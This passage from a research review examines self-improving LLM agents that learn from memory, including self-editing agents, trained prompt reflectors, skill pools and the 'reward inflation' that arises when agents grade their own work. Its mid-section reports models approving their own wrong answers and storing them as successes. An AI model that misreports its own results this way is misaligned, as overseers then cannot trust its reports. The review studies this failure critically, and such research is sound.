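so a new one starts at 0.5, and one with three successes in four uses has 0.67. The system periodically deletes principles with low scores. The score doesn't isolate the effect of a principle, since one that the agent retrieves only for easy questions will do well regardless. It does seem to track quality. In a manual check of 100 principles, 82% of the higher-scoring ones were correct and specific enough to act on, compared with 26% of the lower-scoring ones. The share of misleading principles was 8% in the higher group and 24% in the lower.

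In EvolveR's "online" phase, the agent answers questions using its principles and a search tool, and GRPO updates its weights. The reward depends on whether the answer exactly matches the correct one and on whether it uses the expected format. EvolveR thus needs correct answers to sort the trajectories, score the principles and train the model. The phase is online only in the reinforcement-learning sense. The questions come from training sets, and Wu and colleagues don't test whether the agent keeps improving after deployment.

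The table shows the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Principles available in the test | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No, and none during training | Yes | 32.5% |
| No, but available during training | Yes | 34.0% |
| Yes | No | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 38.2% |

Written principles alone did better than reinforcement learning alone. This is encouraging for developers who can't retrain a model, but the principles still came from trajectories with known outcomes.

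The quality of the notes also depended on the model that wrote them. A 0.5-billion-parameter agent reached 22.0% accuracy with principles written by GPT-4o-mini and 15.0% with its own. A 3-billion-parameter agent did slightly better with its own principles (38.2%) than with GPT-4o-mini's (37.0%). Wu and colleagues suggest that a model uses advice better when it fits the model's own way of working, but a gap of 1.2 points is weak evidence for that.

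### "Dreaming" in a commercial service

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, can consolidate memory between sessions through a process called "dreaming". According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored memories for recurring mistakes, procedures that several agents have settled on and preferences that a team shares, then reorganises the memory. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or approve the changes first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the announcement of dreaming on 6 May 2026. The underlying memory feature, described in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, was already in public beta.

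The evidence for a benefit comes from Harvey, a customer that makes AI tools for lawyers. In Harvey's own tests, its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold, so the original rate must have been below about 17%. The agents remembered ways around problems with particular file types and tools, and a few such notes could make a large difference to an agent that nearly always gets stuck at the same point. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or separate the effect of dreaming from the effect of having any memory. An agent can also complete a document without getting it right.

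Anthropic doesn't specify whether dreaming uses task outcomes. A separate feature provides a substitute signal by having a grader check the agent's output against criteria that the developer must write. The grader doesn't have access to the agent's reasoning, which should reduce the risk that the agent's commentary biases the grade.

### Training a reflector

*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) trains a model, called the reflector, to rewrite the agent's system prompt, whereas Auto-Dreamer's consolidator learned to rewrite notes. The reflector reads three or five trajectories and the system prompt the agent used for them, identifies what went wrong, and writes a new system prompt for the next tasks.

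During training, the reflector writes eight alternative prompts from the same trajectories. The agent then replays the same tasks with each prompt, and GRPO uses the average reward for each prompt to determine which ones to reinforce. Reusing the tasks makes the comparison fair, but it could also teach the reflector to write down their answers. The researchers therefore instruct the reflector to write prompts for future tasks, and they test it on types of task that were not in its training.

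Both the agent and the reflector were Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows success rates on the two held-out types of ALFWorld task.

| Reflector | Cool an object and put it away | Find and place two objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Untrained, three trajectories | 42.4% | 34.6% |
| Trained, three trajectories | 49.2% | 42.5% |
| Untrained, five trajectories | 38.8% | 28.3% |
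| Trained, five trajectories | 48.0% | 41.2% |

Across ALFWorld and the small grid-based games in MiniHack, the trained reflector beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. The improvement over the starting prompt is less certain. In each run, the reflector wrote ten prompts, and the researchers scored all of them on a fixed set of tasks and reported the best score, which favours lucky prompts. Both reflectors were scored this way, so the bias matters less when comparing them with each other.

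The skill transferred only partly to a new environment. Shalev and colleagues trained reflectors on MiniHack and used them on all six types of ALFWorld task. With five trajectories, training improved results on four types and worsened them on two, raising the average from 48% to 54%. With three trajectories, training worsened results on all six, lowering the average from 52% to 44%. The best trained reflector was only about two points ahead of the best untrained one.

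The reflector also needs rewards after training. Each trajectory it reads is labelled with whether the agent succeeded and the total reward. Shalev and colleagues also used a scored set of tasks to choose the final prompt, and they acknowledge that a deployed agent may have no such set.

### Training an agent to use retrieved experience

An agent may also make poor use of the trajectories in its memory. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) address this by adding two similar trajectories to the agent's context for each imitation learning example. They then train the agent to reproduce a successful expert's actions, aiming to teach it to consult past attempts instead of only memorising what to do.

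They trained agents on the easier task types in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and tested them on harder types not seen in training. The table shows success rates for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 model.

| Training | Retrieved trajectories in the test | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| Ordinary imitation | No | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary imitation | Yes | 67.2% | 28.1% |
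| Imitation with retrieved trajectories | Yes | 88.5% | 42.2% |

Learning to use the memory added 21 points on ALFWorld and 14 on ScienceWorld. The model's training did not include the harder tasks, but its memory contained expert trajectories of the same types. In a separate test with three runs, the agent scored 91.8% on ALFWorld with 1,805 such trajectories and still scored 83.6% with only 15. When the memory held only trajectories of the easier types, it scored 41.5%.

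Deployed agents seldom have a library of expert solutions, so the most relevant test used the agent's own attempts instead. On ALFWorld, the trained agent solved 30.6% of the tasks with an empty memory and 60.7% when its memory held its first attempts, all of which had failed. A failed search may still show which cupboards are empty or which commands the simulator rejects.

This result covers a narrow kind of learning from experience, because the agent was retrying the same tasks with its first attempts marked as failures in its memory. Those attempts also seem to come from the model before its fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned agent would have solved about 30% of the tasks. On ScienceWorld, the agent's own attempts raised the success rate only from 3.1% to 4.7%. Adding them to a memory of expert trajectories lowered it from 47.9% to 29.7%, perhaps because poor attempts displaced expert ones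 among the two retrieved examples.

Ferraz and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment, so their results don't show whether an agent that learned to use its memory in ALFWorld could also use it on a website.

### SelfSearch: learning from attempts at self-modification

Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, remove task scores from the preparation altogether. Their agent improves by editing its own code, and its experience consists of records of earlier edits. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can change its instructions, tools and procedures. Each round works as follows:

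1. The agent receives an editable copy of its own code and the records of two earlier editing sessions, including the reasoning, commands, errors and changes.
2. It looks for a weakness that these records reveal, such as a tool that returned too much text.
3. It changes the copy and checks that the change works.
4. The edited copy becomes the agent for the next round.

Two lines of agents develop in parallel for ten rounds and can read each other's records. One line has instructions to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing its approach when something fails. In one case, an agent shortened long search results by cutting out the middle, which could remove the text it was looking for. An agent in the other line noticed the problem in the records and centred the extract on the match. The first line later copied the fix.

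Yang and colleagues then tested both final agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on a sample of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers software repairs in several programming languages. A stronger model did the editing and a cheaper one from the same family did the test tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent and the two agents' average gain in percentage points.

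| Benchmark and model family | Initial agent | Capability agent | Adaptive agent | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 6.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek V4 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 | 7.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 5.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek V4 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 1.3 |
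| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 5.0 |

The most prominent result is one agent's gain of 11.2 points on Terminal-Bench. It solved 16 tasks that the initial agent had failed and failed 6 that the initial agent had solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, and this was the largest of 12 such comparisons. The other agent from the same search gained one task.

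On SWE-bench Multilingual, the DeepSeek adaptive agent solved three more tasks than the initial agent, a gain of 5.0 points, while the capability agent solved one fewer. The adaptive agent also cost 38.5% less to run on the tasks that it and the initial agent both solved.

A developer can tell which of the two agents is better only from their benchmark scores. The DeepSeek agent with the higher Terminal-Bench score was the one that got worse on SWE-bench Multilingual. A developer without task scores should therefore expect the average gain, not the best one. The average gain was positive in all six rows, but these come from only two searches, and Yang and colleagues leave repeated searches to future work.

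Part of the gain may also reflect how basic the initial agent was, since it could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. Both lines soon added a tool for replacing a chosen piece of text, which the final agents used on 71% to 79% of the test tasks. Such a tool is standard in coding agents, so an agent that started with one might gain less. Without the records of earlier edits, average success on SWE-bench Verified was 2.1 points lower with GPT-5.6 and 2.9 points lower with DeepSeek V4, or about three of 120 tasks.

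The search cost $6.52 with GPT-5.6 and $4.03 with DeepSeek V4. Two comparable searches that tested each new version on ten tasks cost more and produced agents that did about as well.

### How much of the evidence is reward-free

The table shows where each scheme uses true outcomes and whether its main test included further learning.

| Scheme | True outcomes in preparation | True outcomes afterwards | Keeps learning in the test |
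|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Experience Replay, hybrid | No scores, but people supplied correct demonstrations | No | Yes |
| Auto-Dreamer | Task scores train the consolidator | Success or failure of every task | Yes |
| EvolveR | Correct answers | No | No |
| Trained reflector | Rewards from replayed tasks | Outcomes, rewards and a scored set of tasks | Yes |
| Training to use retrieved experience | Successful expert trajectories | Stored attempts have outcome marks | Only in the second-attempt test |
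| SelfSearch | No | No | No |

Very little of this evidence comes from hybrid methods that work without a ground-truth reward at every stage. SelfSearch needs no rewards, but its agents stop changing before the test. Early experience followed by reinforcement learning needs a ground-truth reward in its second stage. Contextual Experience Replay comes closest, although its best result relied on human demonstrations.

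Using true rewards only during preparation would suit many developers, but there is also little evidence that it works. Asgari and colleagues tried it with ACE, and the benefit of the prepared playbook was too small to distinguish from noise. Auto-Dreamer and the trained reflector have shown larger gains from preparation, but only when true outcomes were still available during use. Researchers could test whether those gains last by replacing the outcomes with a self-judge's verdicts.

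## How self-graded mistakes build up in memory

When an agent misjudges its own work, the error does more harm in memory than in a single task, because the agent keeps using whatever it approved. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect over hundreds of tasks and uses the term "reward inflation" for wrong attempts entering the memory with scores that are too high.

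### From a wrong verdict to a trusted memory

Suppose the booking agent reserves a room for 3 April instead of 4 March, judges the task a success and stores the trajectory with a score of 1. When a similar request arrives, the system retrieves this trajectory as a successful example, and the agent enters the new date the same way. The judge is the same model and interprets date formats the same way, so it approves the second booking too, and the memory then holds two examples of the same mistake, both marked as successes.

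Asadolahi and colleagues measured how often models approve their own wrong answers. They had three models answer factual questions and grade themselves without seeing the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%, and GPT-5.4 approved 41%. The researchers didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for all three, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

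An inflated score can make an agent more likely to retrieve a mistake or to copy it. Some systems retrieve high-scoring entries more often, such as with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the score and a lower T favours high scores more strongly. For example, if T = 0.5 and a memory holds 90 right entries with a score of 1 and 10 wrong entries with a score of 0, the wrong ones make up 1.5% of what the agent retrieves. If the judge gives the wrong entries a 1 as well, they make up 10%. Other systems retrieve by similarity alone, so the score doesn't affect which entries the agent reads, but the agent is more likely to copy an entry labelled "success".

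### Where the share of wrong memories settles

The loop doesn't have to run out of control. Let p be the wrong share of the trusted memories, meaning those that the judge marked as successes. (In the selection arithmetic, p was the success rate.) The agent's error rate is

e(p) = e₀ + κp,

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how strongly wrong memories raise it. The judge has leniency ℓ and approves right results with probability s, its sensitivity. Among new attempts, a share eℓ is wrong but approved, and a share (1 − e)s is right and approved. As new attempts fill the memory, its wrong share settles where

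p = e(p)ℓ / (e(p)ℓ + (1 − e(p))s).

The right-hand side is one minus the judge's precision, except that the error rate now depends on p itself. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

κ(ℓ − s)p² + (e₀(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ)p − e₀ℓ = 0.

For example, suppose e₀ = 0.4, ℓ = 0.4, s = 0.9 and κ = 0.38. If the agent ignored its memory, 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.54) = 23% of the trusted memories would be wrong. An agent that reads those memories makes errors 49% of the time, and 30% of its newly approved attempts are wrong. That share rises to 32% in the next round and settles at 33%, by which point the agent's error rate is about 53%, compared with 40% if it ignored its memory.

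The value of κ comes from BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing SQL database queries. Asadolahi and colleagues modeled their agent on Memento, an earlier memory system. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, along with the grades it had given itself, and it stored every new attempt. It got 32% of the questions wrong when none of the retrieved memories was an approved mistake, and 61% when all of them were. The slope κ was similar for easy, medium and hard questions, but the estimate depends on how many similar memories are counted. The agent always read four, but recalculating κ from the same run gave 0.15 with only the closest memory and 0.44 with the closest eight. The agent's leniency was 76%, far higher than on the factual questions, and its sensitivity was 90%.

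With these values, the model predicts that 45% of the trusted memories will be wrong. The true figure was 42%. Without feedback, the same formula gives 28%. The memory would become entirely wrong only if κ reached 0.68.

The match is weaker evidence of compounding than it looks, because the 28% applies to an agent that reads only clean memories. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same judge had graded it, about 43% of its approved answers would have been wrong, which is no better than the 42% in the real memory. The loop therefore left the memory no worse than the judge's leniency alone would have. The agent did lose the improvement that a clean memory might have brought, but the size of that loss is uncertain, since a question that resembles past failures may be hard for the same reason they were.

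### Why a stronger judge may not help

A developer might ask a better model to regrade the memory. This works only if the new judge doesn't repeat the agent's mistakes. Let b be the amount by which a stored score exceeds the truth, and let ν be the error in the second judge's score. Part of that error may follow the agent's bias, so

ν = βb + η,

where η is the unrelated part. If the system moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards the second judge's score, the remaining bias is

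b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη.

When β = 1, the first term stays at b whatever the value of α, and the correction only adds noise. In general, the best choice of α removes this share of the bias's variance:

(1 − β)²Var(b) / ((1 − β)²Var(b) + Var(η)).

If the bias and the unrelated error have the same variance, the correction removes half the variance at β = 0, 20% at β = 0.5 and 1% at β = 0.9. A useful check has to correlate with the truth, and its errors have to be unrelated to the agent's own, which Asadolahi and colleagues call the error-independence assumption. Rescaling all the scores can't replace such a check, because a right memory and a wrong one that both score 1 would still be tied.

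The researchers used several checks to lower suspicious scores in a memory of Claude Haiku 4.5's factual answers. The table's last column gives the correlation between the stored scores and the truth after this correction, compared with 0.22 before it.

| Check | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's bias | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Stored scores and truth, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
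| Haiku answers again, to test consistency | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Comparison with retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| True answers | – | – | 0.97 |

The larger GPT models matched the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors also overlapped more with Haiku's. Using a panel of judges didn't solve this, because the two strongest judges' errors had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a combination of judges that the researchers tuned with the true answers reached a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

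The check against retrieved evidence worked far better. Haiku had approved 144 of its 300 answers, and only 15 of those were right. The check lowered the scores of 123 approved answers, all of them wrong. A random choice of 123 approved answers would have included about 13 of the 15 right ones.

Nine out of every ten answers the agent trusted in this memory were wrong, which is extreme. That implies a leniency of at least 45%, so this can't be the same sample that gave 31%. Searching for evidence about a factual question also comes close to looking up the answer, and many agent tasks offer nothing similar. The booking agent's nearest equivalent would be to open its list of reservations and read the date.

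### Repairing the memory with execution checks

For BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues needed a check that doesn't look up answers. Their correction method, LUCID, flags a stored query for any of three reasons:

- The query fails, takes too long or gives different results when it runs twice.
- It returns nothing, although the question expects an answer.
- It searches for a name or other specific text that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an unrelated memory.

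LUCID then changes the memory's score from 1 to 0. The trajectory stays in the memory, but the agent no longer reads it as a success.

These checks miss many wrong queries, but that does little harm if the flags themselves are reliable. Let ρ be the share of flagged memories that are wrong, g the average benefit of demoting a wrong memory and h the average cost of demoting a right one. Demotion helps if ρg > (1 − ρ)h, or

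ρ > h / (g + h).

If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. About 90% of the memories LUCID flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all memories.

Averaged over two task orders, the agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with a self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. LUCID's lead over the self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one order and 3.9 in the other. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, although the lower one starts at just 0.2. The correction probably helped, but two runs are too few to establish the size of the gain. LUCID needs no extra calls to a language model. However, the agent could have used the same checks to detect a broken query and retry it before answering, which none of the three agents did.

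### Random errors and shared errors

This seems to conflict with *ReasoningBank*, where the agent did about equally well with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. Those judges erred at random, so they would rarely approve the same mistake every time.

A judge that shares the agent's blind spots can have the same average leniency as one that doesn't, and still approve every failure on some kinds of task. The memory then contains no warnings about those tasks.

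ReasoningBank stores its lessons without scores, so a lesson can still be sensible even if the verdict behind it was wrong. The BIRD agent instead reads whole past attempts with their grades attached, so a bad query wrongly graded as correct becomes an example to copy.

The results are compatible. Errors shared by an agent and its judge seem to reduce the benefit of a memory more often than they eliminate it. ReasoningBank's main gains came with a real self-judge, which presumably shared some of the agent's errors, and the self-graded agent on BIRD did slightly better than the one without memory. In the Gaia2 experiment by Allard and colleagues, an agent that judged itself gained less than 40% as much as it did with true outcomes. Asadolahi and colleagues similarly conclude that self-grading can help where results that look right usually are right.

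### Wrong lessons from correct verdicts

Judging its own moves more accurately may not be enough to make a model improve. In *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), seven models played text-based games and scored each of their own moves without seeing the true rewards. In a chess game, 36.5% of all moves earned nothing but got a positive score from the model, compared with only 3.2% in a game based on Plants vs. Zombies. The correlation between how well a model had judged its recent moves and how much it improved at its next evaluation was −0.01. Each evaluation had only three episodes, so noise could have hidden a modest effect, but there was no sign of a strong one.

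A correct verdict can also produce a wrong lesson when the outcome depended on luck. Nakayashiki (2026) isolated this in *Lessons from Luck* with 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records, that each had two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that the better one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, the agent picked one tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

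After the better tool failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from that failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The log was the same in both cases, and the lesson gave the models no new observations. If each tool's success rate is at the midpoint of its range, the extra wrong choices would lower the next run's chance of success by about three percentage points.

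The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Six of the 11 models met the study's criterion for letting chance outcomes affect the next decision. Much of the effect came from tasks where the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent. When the log included one, the effect was 4.2 points instead of 18.1. In the tasks without this statement, a continuing fault was a reasonable explanation for the failures, so not all choices of the worse tool were clear errors.

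Lucky successes did almost no harm. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. Failures may have done more harm because ReasoningBank's instruction to find the cause of a failure implies that something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki prints three lessons with advice to switch tools after an error during a run, which the models applied to their first choice in the next session.

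The rate of wrong choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when the model was instructed, in three added sentences, to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. Using a single instruction for both outcomes, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. All the failures in the study were temporary, so the new instructions might also make an agent slower to notice a tool that is permanently broken. The study tests only one lesson that the agent reads once, and it doesn't show how often real agents face such choices.

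### Defective skills in a growing pool

When a model writes new notes with the old ones in its context, a mistake can pass from one note to the next. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a pool of skills, which are short written procedures. The agent attempted the same 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 in five rounds. After each round, a model turned the trajectories into new skills, all of which were in the agent's context in the next round. In a second version, each skill had to pass a gate first.

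| Round | Success without a gate | Skills | Success with a gate | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Without a gate, the agent improved for three rounds and then lost most of the gain. Deleting the eight skills the researchers identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight recovered another 5.0 points. In one case, a faulty skill for handling Git conflicts had led to two more, for merging and rebasing, which remained after the researchers deleted the original.

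Shang and colleagues conclude that such contamination is irreversible, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The model's weights never changed, so a developer who kept a copy of the round-3 pool could restore both the pool and the agent's 62% score. The number of skills may also explain part of the decline from 62% to 50%, since an agent with 171 skills in its context has a lot to read even if most of them are correct. The decline could also partly be chance, because it amounts to only six tasks and the researchers estimate a confidence interval about 30 points wide for each score.

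The gated agent's final lead of 22 points is more convincing, although it was measured on the tasks the skills came from. On 200 short command-line tasks from another benchmark, the gated pool scored 69.0% and the ungated one 65.5%. Both beat an agent with only three handwritten skills, which scored 57.5%, so the large pool was still useful there.

The gate would be hard to copy without true outcomes, because the benchmark's checker scores every trial. A program checks the format of each new skill, the agent tries it on 14 separate tasks, and a language model looks for invented facts or contradictions. A final step adds the skill to the working pool only if it raises the agent's success on the same 14 tasks. Success fell from 72% to 62% without the individual trials, to 64% without the final selection, and by only four points without the language model's review. The trials also use nearly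 a million tokens per task.

*SkillFlow* (2026) reports that incorrect early skills can do lasting harm and that a compact, well-revised library works better than many separate entries. *SkillOps* (2026) describes a set of rules for diagnosing and repairing faults in an existing library. On ALFWorld, an agent with the repaired library solved 79.5% of the tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the strongest competing method. This suggests that repair can be worthwhile, but the score doesn't show whether the repairs removed mistakes that later skills had inherited.

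### An evaluator written once and frozen

An agent with no checker can try to write its own. In SelfSuite, a system by Asgari and colleagues, the agent's own model reads the public description of the environment, its policies and tools, and three unlabeled sample tasks. It then writes one to three judging criteria, which stay the same throughout deployment. After each attempt, a program reads the resulting records, such as an order's current contents, and gives them to the judge as evidence. If the attempt fails, the agent tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores clearly higher.

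This judge is still the agent's own model, so it may overlook the same mistakes as the agent. The independent evidence comes from the records, and SelfSuite could query the simulators' databases directly, which a visitor to a booking site cannot do.

Over five repeats on tau2-bench and AppWorld, SelfSuite averaged 82.4% without labels, against 76.4% for the plain agent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 12.3. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second attempt. In a separate experiment, removing the second attempt lowered the score in every repeat, by 7.8 points on average. Removing the memory lowered the score by 6.4 points on average, but the agent did better without it in two of the five repeats. The evidence that the evaluator helps correct the current task is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps choose what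 to remember.

The researchers also tested whether it would help to have an expert grade ten early tasks. They used six of the grades to propose changes to the evaluator, such as dropping a criterion or moving the pass mark, and the other four to decide whether to accept them. The calibrated version scored 84.4%, a gain of 2.0 points with an interval from 0.2 to 3.8. But the grades changed the evaluator in only one of the five task domains, retail, and most of the gain came on AppWorld, where they changed nothing. The gain more likely arose because the uncalibrated evaluators varied from one repeat to the next, and some were worse than others.

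A frozen evaluator can also be too strict or too lenient for labelling memories. In single runs, newly written evaluators passed only 6% of airline tasks and 17% of AppWorld's normal tasks, although the agent succeeded on at least 66% in every domain. Such strictness mostly wastes time when the verdicts are used for retries, but it would label many good attempts as failures in memory. The calibrated evaluators passed far more attempts, including 13% to 53% of the failed ones, depending on the domain. That range overlaps with how often ordinary self-graders accepted wrong answers to factual questions.

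Letting the evaluator revise its criteria during deployment worked no better than freezing them. The most direct test of how the evaluator affects a memory used the researchers' own version of ACE. The prepared playbook that had lost 3.2 points on tau2-bench through unlabelled updates kept its score when the updates used the calibrated evaluator's verdicts. With ACE's released memory tools, the verdicts made no measurable difference.

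## Whether the gains hold under stricter tests

Most of the gains so far come from comparing one run with a memory to one run without, on tasks in the benchmark's own order. In such a comparison, luck, an easy start or extra computation can look like learning. When researchers repeated some of the experiments under stricter conditions, most of the gains shrank or disappeared.

### What a fair test needs

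The control should be an agent with the same model, prompts and tools but no memory. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 finance tasks, pairs every learning run with one that resets the agent before each task. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) adds a frozen agent, which keeps its notes but no longer updates them. If M is the score, the total gain then splits into two parts:

M_evolving − M_reset = (M_frozen − M_reset) + (M_evolving − M_frozen).

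The frozen score minus the reset score measures the value of having notes, and the evolving score minus the frozen score measures the value of continuing to revise them. Continued revision can hurt performance. In one case, a fixed ACE playbook did better than one that kept changing.

Researchers also need to run each agent several times, because a language model's output varies and websites sometimes fail to load. A chance event early in a run matters more for an agent that learns, because it can change the notes the agent uses on every later task.

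Task order can change which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) had three methods learn from the same five episodes in three different orders, and each method ranked first in one order.

The control should also have the same token budget. Writing and reading notes uses tokens that a plain agent could spend on more steps.

Finally, only new tasks can show whether the notes help beyond the tasks they came from. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the researchers set some tasks aside before learning begins, test the agent on them at intervals with its memory fixed, and never feed the results back. The set of held-out tasks should be large. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points with 50 tasks and 2.5 with 402, the number of ALFWorld tasks in the held-out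 test of *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026).

### Two well-known memories, run again

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye and colleagues retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA, a set of 267 tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and also wrote the notes. They ran each experiment three times, and repeated WebArena and VisualWebArena with the tasks in two shuffled orders. Unlike in the original experiments, the model received the checker's true verdict on every attempt when writing notes. This removes the judge's mistakes, so the test is easier for the memory methods than deployment would be.

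The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Benchmark and agent | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8 | – | – |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9 | – | – |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

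In the default order, ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena was 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points (p = 0.07). That implies a 95% interval from about zero to three points, well below the gains of roughly five to eight points reported in the original paper.

One reason is that the plain agent already solved 55.3% of the 684 tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved only 53.9% of them with ReasoningBank. But the gain from ReasoningBank also shrank with the original model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 7.2 points in the first experiment to 2.0 in the retest. The two experiments used different agent software and different sets of tasks, and either could explain part of the drop.

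### The spread between runs

The plain agent solved 65.4% of the WebArena tasks at least once in three runs, but only 43.3% all three times. The other 22.1% sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This share is enough to estimate the noise in a single run. If the agent solves a task with probability p, three attempts give mixed results with probability

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p),

which is three times the variance of one attempt. If a share m of N tasks gives mixed results, the standard deviation of a run's success rate is therefore about

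√(m / 3N).

The formula gives 0.95 points for WebArena, so two single runs of the same agent would typically differ by more than a point. For the 180 tasks on the software site, it gives 1.8 points, close to the 2.0 that Ye and colleagues measured.

The formula assumes that the result of one task doesn't affect another, which is no longer true once the agent has a memory. With ReasoningBank, the standard deviation on the software site was 3.3 points, and the best of the three runs was 7.8 points above the worst. Across the three benchmarks, adding memory increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. If memory were equally likely to increase or decrease the spread, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 6% of the time, and the evidence is weaker than that because both memories are compared with the same baselines. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank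 increased the spread in only 5 of 12 comparisons. The evidence that single runs are unreliable is stronger than the evidence that memory always makes them less reliable.

### Why a shuffled order hurts

WebArena's tasks are ordered roughly from easy to hard by default. In two of the three task sequences plotted, the plain agent solved about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after task 150. A memory that starts with easy tasks fills up with notes from mostly successful attempts. Users don't sort their requests by difficulty. When the tasks were shuffled, the agent scored four to six points lower with either memory than without one.

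The memories may not be responsible for all of this loss. The published results for the plain agent cover only the default order, and shuffling could make tasks harder for any agent, because WebArena's sites don't reset between tasks. About two-thirds of ReasoningBank's loss in the first shuffle came from the shop's administration pages and the software site, where tasks often change records. Agent Workflow Memory lost similar amounts there. On the forum, neither memory scored noticeably below the plain agent. Running the plain agent in the same shuffled orders would show how much of the loss comes from the memories.

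### Underspecification

Ye and colleagues read samples of ReasoningBank's notes and found many that were sensible in general but useless to the agent. They attribute this to underspecification, meaning that the model writing the notes lacks information about what the agent can do or what the task means.

For example, the writer lacked the information that the agent could only use a browser, so it kept recommending programming interfaces. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, but there was no user to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until time ran out.

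Ambiguous requests led to stranger notes. In one WebArena task, the user says they grind their teeth and asks to see something that could help. The intended answer was a mouth guard from the shop, but the agent gave medical advice without opening the shop. After this failure, the writer produced a note about gathering details of a patient's symptoms before giving guidance.

Even the "true" verdict was sometimes wrong. When a user asked how much they had spent on a certain day, the agent correctly answered $0.00. The checker accepted only "0" and recorded a failure, so the writer made up a reason for the failure and advised checking for purchases under other accounts.

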